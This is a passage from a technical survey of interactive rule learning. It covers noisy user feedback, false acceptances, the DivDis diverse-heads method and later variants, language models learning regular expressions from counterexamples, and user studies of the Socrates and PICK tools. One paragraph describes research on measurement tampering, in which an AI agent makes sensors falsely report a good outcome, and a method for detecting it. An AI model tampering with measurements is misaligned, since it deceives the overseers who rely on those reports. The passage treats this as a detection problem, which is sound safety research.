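Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe (2017), in *A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning*, allow any reply to be wrong, including an acceptance. They represent the candidate rules as points in a network and connect two points if a user who sees one rule could suggest the other as an improvement. The only condition on the network is that every correct suggestion lies on a shortest path from the proposed rule to the intended one. A row of possible age limits meets this condition, because the reply "shorter" points to the next shorter limit, which is on the way to all the others in that direction.

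In a more useful example, the user sees a ranked list of search results and points out two neighbours in the wrong order. If the learner just swaps them and shows the list again, ten items may take 45 corrections. A learner that keeps track of all 3,628,800 possible rankings needs at most 21 if every reply is right, because it always proposes a ranking for which any correction rules out at least half of the remaining candidates.

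Such a ranking always exists, because the ranking with the smallest total distance to the remaining candidates qualifies. If some correction to it were consistent with more than half of them, moving one step in that direction would bring the learner closer to more candidates than it moved away from. The total distance would then fall, which is impossible because it was already as small as possible. The proposal is also always a proper ranking, whereas a majority vote on each pair of items might put A above B, B above C and C above A. Braverman and colleagues point out that a user would naturally reject such a result as nonsense.

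To handle wrong replies, the learner starts by giving every candidate a weight of 1. Suppose each reply is right with probability p, which must be more than one half. After each reply, the learner multiplies the weight of each candidate consistent with it by p and the weight of each other candidate by 1 − p. It then chooses its next proposal by weight instead of by number of candidates.

For example, suppose a user wants to delete emails older than one month, the possible limits are one, two and three months, and p is 0.8. The user gets the first reply wrong:

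| Proposal and reply | Weight of 1 month | Weight of 2 months | Weight of 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 months: "longer" (wrong) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 months: "shorter" (right) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 2 months: "shorter" (right) | 0.128 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

A learner that eliminates candidates would have discarded the right answer after the first reply. Here the second reply cancels the effect of the error, and after the third the right limit has four times the weight of either alternative.

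The learner needs more questions when some replies may be wrong. The main term in Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe's limit is log₂ N divided by 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures the uncertainty in a single reply. For the ranking of ten items, this term is about 41 questions if 90% of replies are right, 78 if 80% are, and 750 if only 60% are. Wrong replies can also make the computation much harder. When all replies are correct, the learner can efficiently choose good rankings to propose by drawing random rankings that fit the replies. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe prove that, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false, no efficient method can do this sampling in general when replies may be wrong.

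### False acceptances and wrong counterexamples

If the user makes a mistake, a learner that eliminates candidates and stops at the first acceptance can run out of candidates or stop at a wrong rule. Suppose the email user wants to delete everything without an attachment, and the assistant proposes to delete everything from mailing lists. The user objects that a certain newsletter should stay, wrongly believing that it has an attachment. The assistant eliminates every rule that would delete this newsletter, including the right one. If the newsletter is recent and already opened, the age rule and the unopened rule remain. A careful user will reject both, leaving the assistant with no candidates. This shows that a reply was wrong or that the right rule was never on the list, and the assistant can start again.

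If the user instead accepts the mailing-list rule by mistake, the assistant asks no more questions and begins deleting emails by that rule. Nothing in the procedure reveals the error, so the user finds out only when emails go missing or pile up.

The risk of a false acceptance grows with every faulty rule the user has to review. Suppose a user detects a faulty rule with probability 0.8, always accepts the right one, and sees five faulty rules before it. The learner reaches the right rule only if the user rejects all five. If the detections are independent, this happens with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the process ends with a faulty rule about 67% of the time.

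| Faulty rules before the right one | Reviewer detects 80% | Reviewer detects 95% | Reviewer detects 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 33% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 1% | 36% | 82% |

The last row applies to the halving algorithm, which may need 20 counterexamples to find one rule among a million. If the reviewer detects 80% of faulty rules, a run that needs all 20 would reach the right rule about once in a hundred attempts. Methods that need fewer proposals therefore reduce the risk of a false acceptance, if their proposals are equally easy to judge. The detection rate is unlikely to stay constant, because later proposals tend to be closer to the intended rule and their faults may be harder to see, though accepting one of them may also do less damage.

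A similar problem affects language models that write programs until one passes a set of tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that further attempts cannot make the tests any less likely to pass a wrong program. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the resulting limit. If a candidate is right with probability r, and the check accepts right candidates with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, the final choice is right with a probability of at most

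rt / (rt + (1 − r)f).

Suppose one candidate program in six is right, and the check accepts every right candidate and 20% of the wrong ones. Then only half of the accepted candidates are right, and generating a thousand more would not raise this 50% limit. If the check never accepted a wrong program, rejecting a right one would only cause a delay, since the model could write it again. A learner that permanently eliminates rejected rules can't return to a right rule it has rejected.

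Stroebl and colleagues also tested what happens when a wrong program does harm rather than just providing no benefit. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even if attempts cost nothing. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that finally passes on a hard task is more likely to be wrong. When a wrong program did more harm than a right one did good, it was sometimes best not to use a weak model at all.

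### Repeated review and independent errors

One remedy is to have several people review each rule and accept it only if they all approve. If each reviewer detects 80% of faulty rules independently of the others, two reviewers detect 96% and three detect 99.2%. The chance of rejecting five faulty rules in a row rises from 33% with one reviewer to 82% with two and 96% with three. But the right rule must also pass every review. If each reviewer wrongly rejects it 5% of the time, it passes three reviews only 86% of the time. A majority vote of three reviewers wrongly rejects the right rule less often, but it detects only 89.6% of faulty rules and rejects five in a row only 58% of the time.

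Weighting is another remedy, because it treats an acceptance as evidence instead of a final decision. In Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe's model with p = 0.8, accepting one of six equally likely candidates raises its share of the total weight from 17% to only 44%. A second acceptance raises it to 76% and a third to 93%. At the end, their algorithm proposes each surviving candidate many times and returns one that the user accepts at least half the time. With three survivors and a 5% limit on the overall chance of failure, it would propose each one 32 times.

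Both remedies require the errors to be independent. In the weighting model, each reply must be right with probability p whatever the previous replies were. A person who sees the same rule 32 times will probably remember the first answer or overlook the same fault again. Angluin and colleagues call errors persistent if repeating a question always produces the same answer, and note that repetition cannot correct such errors. Different reviewers may also miss the same fault. Suppose each reviewer detects 80% of faulty rules, but one faulty rule in ten has a fault that nobody notices. Even with unlimited reviewers, the detection rate cannot exceed 90%, and the chance of detecting five faulty rules in a row cannot exceed 59%.

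Iyengar measured how strongly the errors of eight language models overlapped when they judged answers to mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Replacing a single judgement with a majority of nine, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. A majority vote makes an accepted answer more trustworthy only if it increases the acceptance of right answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones. On these problems it did not, and the extra judgements had almost no effect on the final results. On a set of difficult science questions, the majority accepted about a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single judge did, and the share of correct final answers rose by up to 4.8 percentage points. The condition for a majority vote to help also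 applies to human reviewers.

If errors are persistent, asking a different question is more useful than having the same rule reviewed again. After someone accepts a rule, the learner can ask for labels on cases where that rule and its closest alternatives disagree, or run Angluin's check on random cases. Labels can reveal a fault that every reviewer of the rule missed, as long as the person labels the cases correctly.

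## Computer experiments in which every answer is correct

In many computer experiments on choosing among rules, a program answers the learner's queries instead of a person. It looks up each answer in a dataset whose correct labels the researchers already know. Such experiments can measure how many correct answers a learner needs and whether its candidates included the right rule, but not how long a person would take to answer, how often the person would be wrong, or whether they would understand a rule on the screen.

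In 2022, Lee and colleagues proposed a method called Diversify and Disambiguate, or DivDis, for problems like the cows on grass and camels on sand. DivDis first trains a neural network to represent several rules that fit the data, then uses a little extra information to choose one of them.

### Training heads that disagree

A DivDis network has one shared body and several output layers, called heads. The body turns an image or text into a list of features, and each head turns these features into its own answer. Each head is therefore a separate hypothesis, although the heads share nearly all the network's parameters.

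Training requires two sets of data. The source data have labels but leave the rule open, as the cow and camel pictures do. The target data have no labels, but they include cases that break the pattern, such as cows on sand. The network learns by minimising

Σᵢ L_fit(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ),

where fᵢ is head number i, and the constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the last two terms.

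- L_fit is the usual cross-entropy loss on the source data. It is low when a head gives a high probability to the correct labels, so every head has to fit the labelled examples.
- L_MI is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the target data, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. It compares how often each pair of answers occurs with how often it would occur if the heads were independent.
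- L_reg compares how often a head gives each answer on the target data with an expected proportion, usually the one in the source data. Without this term, a head could reduce the mutual information to zero by answering "cow" to every target picture.

Suppose the target data contain 100 pictures, 25 for each combination of animal and background. A head that follows the animal and a head that follows the background agree on 50 pictures and disagree on the other 50. Knowing one head's answer doesn't help to predict the other's, so their mutual information is zero. Two heads that were identical, or that always gave opposite answers, would have a mutual information of one bit, the maximum for two possible answers. Lee and colleagues chose independence over maximum disagreement because a head that reverses another head's answers still relies on the same features.

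In a simple test with points on a plane, both heads first learned almost the same rule. After about 100 training steps they diverged, and each came to rely on a different coordinate. Each training step takes roughly twice as much time and memory as in ordinary training, because the network processes a batch of target data as well as a batch of source data.

### Three ways of choosing a head

Lee and colleagues describe three ways of choosing a head after training. Their default is active querying, in which the program adds up the differences between the heads' predictions for each target case, requests labels for the cases with the largest totals, and keeps the head that gets the most right. Most of their experiments used two heads and 16 labels.

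In random querying, people label a random sample of target cases. They can do this before training begins, but the heads will agree on many of the cases, and labels for those do not help to choose between the heads. Getting 16 useful labels takes an average of 32 random labels if two heads disagree on half of the target cases, and 160 if they disagree on 10%.

The remaining option is to inspect what each head relies on. Lee and colleagues did this with images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. In the source data, a zero always appears with a car and a one with a truck. They used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. On one source image, both heads gave the correct answer, but one relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Anyone who knows that the answer should depend on the vehicle can pick the right head from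 that image, without labelled target data.

A person who chooses a head by labelling still judges single cases, answering questions such as "car or truck?" without ever seeing a head. Inspecting the heads means judging the rule itself, with a single image as an illustration. No label for that image could have separated the heads, because both fit it. However, the demonstration had no participants, and the researchers knew which half of the image mattered, so experiments with people are needed to find out whether others interpret such explanations correctly.

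### Results

The main tests used datasets from which Lee and colleagues had removed every exception to a misleading pattern. In Waterbirds, each image shows a bird pasted onto a background, and the source data kept only water birds on water and land birds on land. In a set of celebrity portraits, the task was to tell whether the mouth was slightly open, and whether the person wore lipstick always predicted the answer. In MultiNLI, the task was to decide how two sentences are related, and words such as "never" identified the contradictions.

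The table shows worst-group accuracy, which is a method's accuracy on the combination of label and misleading feature where it does worst. In Waterbirds, that combination might be land birds on water.

| Method | Waterbirds | Portraits | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Ordinary training | 7.0% | 57.0% | 22.8% |
| JTT | 26.5% | 51.2% | 40.5% |
| Group DRO | 47.1% | 59.3% | 39.8% |
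| DivDis | 82.4% | 85.6% | 71.5% |

JTT and Group DRO are established methods that give more weight to exceptions in the training data. In this experiment there were none, and neither method used the unlabelled target data, so DivDis was almost certain to do better.

When Lee and colleagues trained two separate networks in the ordinary way and applied DivDis's selection step to them, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 36.0%. The labels were therefore of little use without heads that had learned different rules. Lee and colleagues also compared DivDis with two methods that use labelled target cases for further training, one of which retrains only the network's last layer. DivDis did better with four labels than either method did with 128.

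DivDis did worse than other methods on some tests. On portraits in which wavy hair always went with high cheekbones, its worst-group accuracy was 67.1%, compared with 71.9% for ordinary training and 83.7% for Group DRO. On the original version of the portrait benchmark, which includes some exceptions, DivDis reached 55.0%, while JTT reached 81.1% when researchers could tune it with labels for the misleading feature.

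The gains on medical images were smaller. For the X-rays of collapsed lungs, Lee and colleagues measured how reliably a classifier ranks a diseased patient above a healthy one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For patients without a drain, the score rose from 0.717 with ordinary training to 0.737 with DivDis. For patients with a drain, it fell from 0.904 to 0.902. On tissue samples from a hospital absent from the labelled data, DivDis detected tumours with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled data.

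### Why a few labels are enough

Training a network means setting millions of parameters, but choosing between two trained heads has only two possible outcomes. When the heads give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so a correct label is evidence for that head over the other.

Suppose the better head is right on 90% of the cases where the two disagree. Sixteen correct labels fail to favour it only if it is wrong on at least eight of them. If the cases are independent, the probability of this is

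Σₖ₌₈¹⁶ C(16, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁶⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.00006,

or about one in 16,000, and most of that is the chance of an eight-all tie. The table gives the same probability for other cases:

| Better head is right on | 1 label | 5 labels | 16 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of disagreements | 10% | 0.9% | 0.006% |
| 75% of disagreements | 25% | 10% | 2.7% |
| 60% of disagreements | 40% | 32% | 28% |

On the images of digits and vehicles, one actively chosen label was enough to find the better head, while random querying succeeded with 32 labels. Active querying picks the cases on which the heads differ most, rather than a random sample of their disagreements. The better head may do better or worse on these cases than on the other disagreements, so the figures in the table are only a guide.

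For randomly chosen labels, Lee and colleagues prove a general limit. Suppose there are N heads, and the best one is more accurate than the second-best by Δ. To find the best head with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

(2/Δ²) × ln(2N/δ)

labels. With two heads that are right on 90% and 50% of target cases, and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to 55 labels. With 100 heads and the same gap it comes to 104, because the number of heads only enters through a logarithm. The gap matters much more. If two heads differ by only ten percentage points, the limit is 877 labels, though choosing the wrong head then does less harm.

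All of these numbers depend on correct labels. If a person mislabels each case with a probability of 20%, the better head in the 90% example will match only 74% of the labels, and 16 labels will fail to favour it 3.4% of the time instead of 0.006%. If the person mislabels 40% of cases, the 16 labels will fail to favour it 34% of the time. These figures assume that the errors are independent. But a labeller in a hurry might take any bird on a lake for a water bird, which is the mistake the background head makes, and more labels from this person would further favour the wrong head. The simulated labels in the DivDis experiments could not contain such an error.

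### When no head is right

Labelling more examples cannot help a user select a good head if the network has not learned one. Lee and colleagues tested this with images made of four small pictures, any one of which was enough to predict the label in the source data. A network with four heads should ideally have learned one rule for each picture. Its best heads reached 99.4% accuracy for handwritten digits, 75.1% for house numbers and 66.1% for clothing. For photographs of vehicles or animals, the best head reached only 53.4%, where guessing would give 50%, so a user who wanted that rule would have had no useful head to choose.

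*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) shows that heads can be made to differ without any of them being good. Suppose the right answer to each of four new cases is "yes". Seven heads could give the answers YYNN, YNYN, YNNY, NNYY, NYNY, NYYN and NNNN. Any two of these heads agree on at most two cases, but none is right on more than two. The paper proves that, for n new cases, 2n − 1 heads can differ this much without any of them beating random guessing.

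Real networks often do better, because their design and earlier training make them more likely to learn some features than others, so the choice of network matters. On two image datasets, Benoit and colleagues found a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between the best network and the second-best, and no network was best on both. Using up to five heads instead of two did not close the gap. With 64 heads, DivDis did worse. These comparisons assumed that someone always picks the best available head, so the failures came entirely from the heads.

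With two heads and yes-or-no answers, the user can learn from the labels that neither head is right. If each head is right on half of their disagreements, the winner will match at least 13 of 16 labels only about 2% of the time. A head that is right on 90% of the disagreements will do so 93% of the time. An assistant could therefore reject both heads if neither reached 13, which would serve the same purpose as a "none of these" option in a multiple-choice query.

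This check does not detect errors that the heads share. If both heads wrongly classify a penguin as a land bird, active querying will not select it for labelling. The same problem affects systems that use a single model and request labels for the cases where it is least certain. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) illustrates this with a small classification problem in which a misleading feature makes the model confident and wrong. To find shared errors, a system needs some labels for cases on which its heads agree. If the heads share an error on 10% of those cases, labelling 16 of them at random has an 81% chance of revealing at least one error. If they share an error on 1%, the chance is 15%.

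### Later work on diverse heads

DivDis works best when the two features are unrelated in the target data. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) introduced D-BAT, which trains each new model to disagree with the earlier ones on as many target cases as possible and works best when the features always conflict. Benoit and colleagues found that accuracy could drop by up to 30 percentage points when the target data did not suit the method.

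*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes ACE, a method that requires only a minimum rate of disagreement. Suppose the user expects two rules to differ on at least 10% of 1,000 target pictures. ACE finds the 50 pictures on which the first head leans most towards "no" and the second towards "yes", and the 50 on which they lean most the other way. It then trains the heads to disagree more confidently on those 100 pictures, without training them to disagree on the rest.

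Across six datasets, ACE outperformed DivDis and D-BAT when the assumed minimum was correct and fairly close to the true rate. ACE did poorly when the true rate was below the assumed minimum. On the original Waterbirds data, which contain some exceptions, ACE with a minimum of 50% had a worst-group accuracy of 70.9%, compared with 67.7% for DivDis, but this difference is small relative to the variation between runs. The other head improved more, identifying the background correctly in 90.7% of images, up from 72.9% with DivDis. A head that follows the background this closely might be easier to describe to a person than one that mixes background and bird. Daniels and colleagues used the test labels to decide which head stood for which feature, so their figures exclude any errors in choosing between heads.

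They also applied ACE to measurement tampering, in which an AI agent makes the sensors report a good outcome when the real outcome is bad. In one test, the sensors report whether a diamond is still in a vault. One head should learn "the diamond is there" and the other "the sensors report that it is there". The agent in this test never tampers when the diamond is safe, so whenever the heads disagree, the head that tracks the diamond must answer "no". This fact about the whole task identifies the right head without any labels. ACE came within one percentage point of the best method on this test, which looks for signs of tampering directly. On a second test, which used written stories, ACE did worse than that method but much better than the other baselines.

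Other work replaces the choice of a single head with a weighted vote. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) presents HyRe, a method in which 100 heads judge which of two chatbot responses is better. As in Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe's method, errors reduce a candidate's weight instead of eliminating it, and each wrong answer on a labelled example divides a head's weight by about 2.7. The smaller of two models originally scored 88.4% on a standard test, without the extra heads. With equally weighted heads it scored 87.1%, which fell to 86.5% after one example from each dataset, then rose to 88.5% after five and 89.7% after ten. The best possible weights would have given 93.1%. The examples brought no improvement on four other datasets, which involved changes such as new locations rather than different preferences. The researchers suspect that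 the heads could not represent the behaviour these datasets required.

People can also use labels to choose among models that others have trained. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 26 image and text tasks. Its method, CODA, first estimates each model's strengths and weaknesses by comparing its answers with the combined answer of all the models. It then requests the labels that should reveal most about which model is best. On more than half the tasks, CODA needed fewer than 25 labels to find a model within one percentage point of the best, and on more than 80% it needed fewer than 100. Earlier methods often needed several hundred or several thousand. CODA's starting estimates could be misleading if most models share an error, because a model that avoids the error will look worse until labels show otherwise.

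Several recent papers look for better candidates or better cases to ask about. *DIVERSE* searches for small adjustments to a trained network's internal features, without retraining it, to produce variants that are about as accurate but behave differently. *REALITrees* (2026) draws its candidates from the decision trees that fit the data almost equally well. According to the paper, a committee of randomly built trees can miss the real pattern entirely, for example when only two of 20 features matter. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) searches for the smallest change to an observed situation that makes two models predict different outcomes. A case close to a real one may be easier for a person to judge than the case on which the models differ most.

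### Language models that learn from counterexamples

DivDis and its successors mostly rely on labels. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (Liu, Sala and colleagues, June 2026) tested equivalence queries with a language model as the learner. The model had to identify a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings. For example, (ab|ac)\* describes the strings made by joining any number of "ab"s and "ac"s in any order. Every regular expression corresponds to a finite automaton, so this is the problem that Angluin's L\* solves.

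The learner has at most 12 rounds and proposes a pattern in each. A program converts the proposed and intended patterns into automata and computes exactly where they differ. If they differ, it returns up to 250 counterexamples, including both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected strings if both exist.

Liu and colleagues compared three arrangements using the open model gpt-oss-120b. In the first, the model received only randomly chosen, labelled strings, up to 3,000 of them. In the second, it received counterexamples. In the third, it received counterexamples and also had to explain what was wrong with its previous pattern before proposing a new one. A program then checked whether the new pattern was valid and fitted every example so far. If it failed, the model had up to three attempts to repair it.

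The table shows how often the model found a pattern equivalent to the intended one. Depth is the number of repetitions nested inside one another. The extended patterns also allow operations such as "and" and "not".

| Feedback | Simple, depth 1 | Simple, depth 3 | Simple, depth 4 | Extended, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labelled strings | 50.8% | 27.0% | 3.2% | 38.9% |
| Counterexamples | 92.1% | 61.9% | 23.8% | 68.5% |
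| Counterexamples, explanation and repair | 100.0% | 77.8% | 38.1% | 74.1% |

The repair step was necessary because the model often proposed patterns that contradicted examples it had already seen, which a learner that keeps an explicit candidate set cannot do. On simple patterns of depth 2, success fell from 85.7% to 66.7% without the repair step and to 76.2% without the explanations. On the extended patterns, removing the explanations did not reduce success. These comparisons used about 20 runs each, so small differences are weak evidence. Having the model propose ten patterns at each repair attempt and keeping the best did not help.

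The model probably had a low success rate at depth 4 more because it struggled to turn examples into a pattern than because it lacked information. The automata for the simple patterns had between three and nine states and an alphabet of three letters. L\* would identify any of them with at most nine proposals, although it would also need a few hundred labels for strings it chose itself, which the language model could not request. The depth of the pattern also predicted the model's difficulties better than the number of states, which determines how many questions L\* needs. A stronger model, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, solved 85.7% of the depth-4 problems with the same kind of feedback.

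Grouping counterexamples raised success from 47.6% to 85.7% on simple patterns of depth 2. Instead of listing strings such as "S2#run" and "S8#run" separately, the program could combine them into "S[0-9]#run", which means that the proposal is wrong for every digit in that position. A grouped counterexample falls between a single case and a whole rule. People often give similar feedback, as when an email user objects that "no message from my bank should go" instead of naming one message.

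A person could not do what the program did in this experiment. It compared the proposed pattern completely with the intended one, never accepted a wrong pattern, and could produce 250 counterexamples in a round. A person would have to find the faults by reading the pattern or trying out strings, and might give one counterexample or none. Liu and colleagues point out that a teacher does not need to know the intended pattern and could instead check proposals against tests or other known requirements. Such a teacher would accept any wrong pattern that passed its checks, so the success rates in the table do not apply to it.

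## Experiments that compare the two kinds of question directly

Simulations that assume perfect answers cannot show which kinds of question people answer correctly. Three studies tested this by giving people different kinds of question about similar tasks, and their results seem to conflict. In a study of a tool called Socrates, people did better when they chose among described behaviours than when they worked out the correct result for a single case. In a study of another tool, PICK, people did better when they judged single cases than when they chose among complete rules. In a study of FlashProg, people made similar numbers of errors whether they browsed alternative programs or answered questions about cases, but they used the questions far more than the browsing.

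### Socrates: choosing among described behaviours

*Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for identifying which of many candidate programs a user wants. Each question describes a situation and offers a few possible outcomes, usually three or four. For example, if a table contains several rows for the same user, should the program return one row per user, one row per user and date, or one row per original record? Every candidate program must lead to exactly one of the outcomes, so a correct answer keeps one group of candidates and eliminates all the others.

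Socrates gives each possible question a score:

1 − (size of the largest group ÷ number of candidates) − λ × complexity

The complexity is the number of conditions in the question, and the constant λ sets how much simplicity matters. The rest of the formula is the smallest share of candidates that an answer could eliminate. If a question divides 12 candidates into three groups of four, every answer eliminates 67% of them. If it divides them into groups of ten, one and one, an answer may eliminate only 17%.

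Comparing every combination of situation and outcomes would take too long, so Socrates builds each question in steps:

1. For each pair of candidates, it finds conditions under which the two would give different results.
2. It combines some of these conditions into one situation that separates as many pairs as possible, with a penalty for each condition.
3. It works out what each candidate would do in that situation and merges the candidates into a few groups of similar size.
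4. For each group, it finds the shortest description that fits the group's results and no other group's.
5. A language model, GPT-4o, translates the question into English.

The fourth step keeps the options short. Suppose three programs add up two columns of a table, but one first deletes every row that starts with a negative number, and another first deletes every row that starts with zero. Socrates describes a table whose two rows start with −1 and 0. The phrase "the table has 2 rows" is then enough to identify the program that deletes nothing, so the question can leave out the sums. The translation into English has no formal check, so a mistake there could mislead the user. Barnaby and colleagues consider this risk negligible because the conditions come from a small, fixed vocabulary.

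The main example is a user called Alice who wants to blur every face in her photographs except her own. She edits one photograph to show what she means, but several other rules would have produced the same picture. Socrates asks her to imagine a photograph of three people and say which faces should stay sharp. Alice is blonde and smiling. Person X is smiling, has hair of another colour, and stands furthest to the left. Person Y is blonde and not smiling.

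| Keep a face sharp if it... | Alice | Person X | Person Y | Matching answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is Alice's | sharp | blurred | blurred | Only Alice |
| is smiling | sharp | sharp | blurred | Alice and Person X |
| has blonde hair | sharp | blurred | sharp | Alice and Person Y |
| is furthest to the left | blurred | sharp | blurred | None of the above |

One answer separates all four rules, and Alice does not have to find a suitable photograph or study a crowded one.

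### Simulated results

Barnaby and colleagues first tested Socrates on 157 tasks, using a program that always answered its questions correctly. Of these tasks, 80 were on transforming tables, 15 on JSON (a text format for nested data), 37 on editing images and 25 on searching for images. Each task started with two examples and a set of candidate programs that fitted them, on average 50 candidates for a table task and about 1,100 for an image-editing task. The set always included the right program.

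Socrates found the right program in every task. Three other methods ask for the correct output on a chosen input. Of these, SampleSy succeeded in 77.5% of the table and JSON tasks, LearnSy in 76.2% of the same tasks, and SmartLabel in 85.5% of the image tasks. These labelling methods failed mostly because they choose their questions from a fixed collection of inputs. Once the remaining candidates agree on the whole collection, the methods return one candidate at random, even if the candidates differ on other inputs. Socrates can describe situations that the collection lacks. Since all the answers were correct, the failures do not show that labels are harder to give.

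The methods needed a similar number of questions in most domains, about four or five per task. On JSON tasks, Socrates needed an average of 5.6 questions and SampleSy needed 2.6, but SampleSy often stopped at a wrong program. Socrates needed about twice as many questions when it used any situation that separated two candidates instead of searching for the best situation.

### The study with students

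Barnaby and colleagues then recruited 18 computer science students who could program. Each student worked in three of the four domains, doing one task with Socrates and another with a labelling method in each domain. Before the questions began, students had two minutes to study a short description of the task and one example. To label a case, they typed out the correct table or JSON object, or selected the right objects in a photograph.

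| Domain | Correct, multiple choice | Correct, labels | Seconds, multiple choice | Seconds, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 93.8% | 86.7% | 60.5 | 98.8 |
| JSON | 77.8% | 54.1% | 59.9 | 70.5 |
| Image editing | 88.2% | 57.9% | 45.5 | 38.6 |
| Image search | 92.3% | 57.8% | 25.6 | 21.2 |
| Overall | 88.5% | 64.1% | 48.2 | 55.9 |

The overall difference in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.00004). The difference in time was significant only for tables, where the students had to type the most.

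Guessing explains little of the 88.5% result. If students who did not know the answer picked at random from four options, about 85% of all students would have had to know it. With three options, about 83% would have had to.

A user normally has to answer several questions correctly in a row. If the answers are independent, four multiple-choice answers are all correct about 61% of the time (0.885⁴), and four labels only about 17% (0.641⁴). This is the same kind of compounding as with false acceptances, where one mistake can decide the outcome. A more detailed estimate uses each domain's own accuracy and the average number of questions in the simulations:

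| Domain | All multiple-choice answers correct | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | 75% | 48% |
| JSON | 25% | 20% |
| Image editing | 60% | 13% |
| Image search | 73% | 8% |

For JSON, the larger number of multiple-choice questions cancels most of their advantage in accuracy. But SampleSy found the right JSON program in only 62.7% of simulated tasks even with perfect labels, so its success rate would be lower still once labelling errors are counted. All these figures are probably too low in one respect, because errors tend to cluster in particular people and tasks, which makes unbroken runs of correct answers more common than the averages suggest.

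A wrong answer can also have different consequences in the two formats. Every option in a Socrates question matches at least one candidate, so a wrong choice eliminates the right program and leaves other candidates that look acceptable. A wrong label may match no candidate. For example, one student who had to count the messages at each email address wrote 2 instead of 3 in one cell. If no candidate program produces that table, the system can detect the error and ask again.

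### PICK: judging cases instead of reading rules

Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, tested PICK, a tool that mainly asks users to label single cases. A user describes a rule in English, such as "Unix filepaths", and a language model generates roughly four candidate regular expressions. PICK then computes short strings on which the candidates disagree and shows them two at a time. The user accepts or rejects each string, or answers "unsure", which has no effect on the candidates.

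Each reply is a vote. If the user accepts a string, every candidate that matches it gets an upvote and every other candidate gets a downvote. If the user rejects a string, the candidates that match it get a downvote, but the others get no upvote. This prevents a candidate from winning merely because the user disliked the alternatives. Two downvotes eliminate a candidate, and the last one left needs at least one upvote to win. In a sample run, four strings are enough:

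| String | User's reply | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| /a/a | accept | up | down | down | up |
| ../a/ | accept | down | up | down (out) | up |
| /a | accept | up | down (out) | | up |
| // | reject | down (out) | | | no vote |

In early trials, a single downvote eliminated a candidate, and many participants ended up with no candidates at all. Requiring two downvotes made this less common. If someone judges each string correctly 95% of the time and makes eight independent judgements, the right rule survives 94% of the time, compared with 66% if one downvote were enough. When two candidates differ on only one string, however, PICK has to lower the threshold to one, and a single mistake can again determine which candidate survives.

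Prasad and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They compared three groups of 50 people, all with programming experience. One group chose a rule from a list and could answer that none was correct or that they were unsure. The other two groups judged cases in PICK, one with the list of rules on screen and one without. All three groups worked on four regular expressions. In a separate study, three more groups of 50 worked on access-control policies, which determine who may do what in a computer system. A policy for a gradebook, for example, must specify whether someone who is both a student and a teaching assistant may grade an assignment.

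| Problem | Chose from a list of rules | Judged cases, rules visible | Judged cases, rules hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a's and b's | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates (no correct rule offered) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Accounting policy | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Gradebook policy | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Technology policy | 46% | 60% | 64% |

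Judging cases gave a higher percentage than the list on every problem. The difference was statistically significant for both PICK groups on the words, the dates and the accounting policy. It was significant on times only with the rules hidden, and on the gradebook policy only with them visible. Neither group's difference was significant on variable names or the technology policy. Showing the rules alongside the cases made no significant difference on any problem.

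The word problem shows what people miss when they read a rule. A valid word has at least two letters, all of them a or b, with a b in every even position. Nineteen of the 50 people with the list chose `((a|b)b)+`, which looks right but matches only words with an even number of letters, so it wrongly rejects "aba". Someone who sees "aba" can check it in a few seconds, but someone reading the pattern has to think of trying a word with three letters. Even among the 13 people in the list group who said they regularly used regular expressions, nobody got both the word problem and the date problem right.

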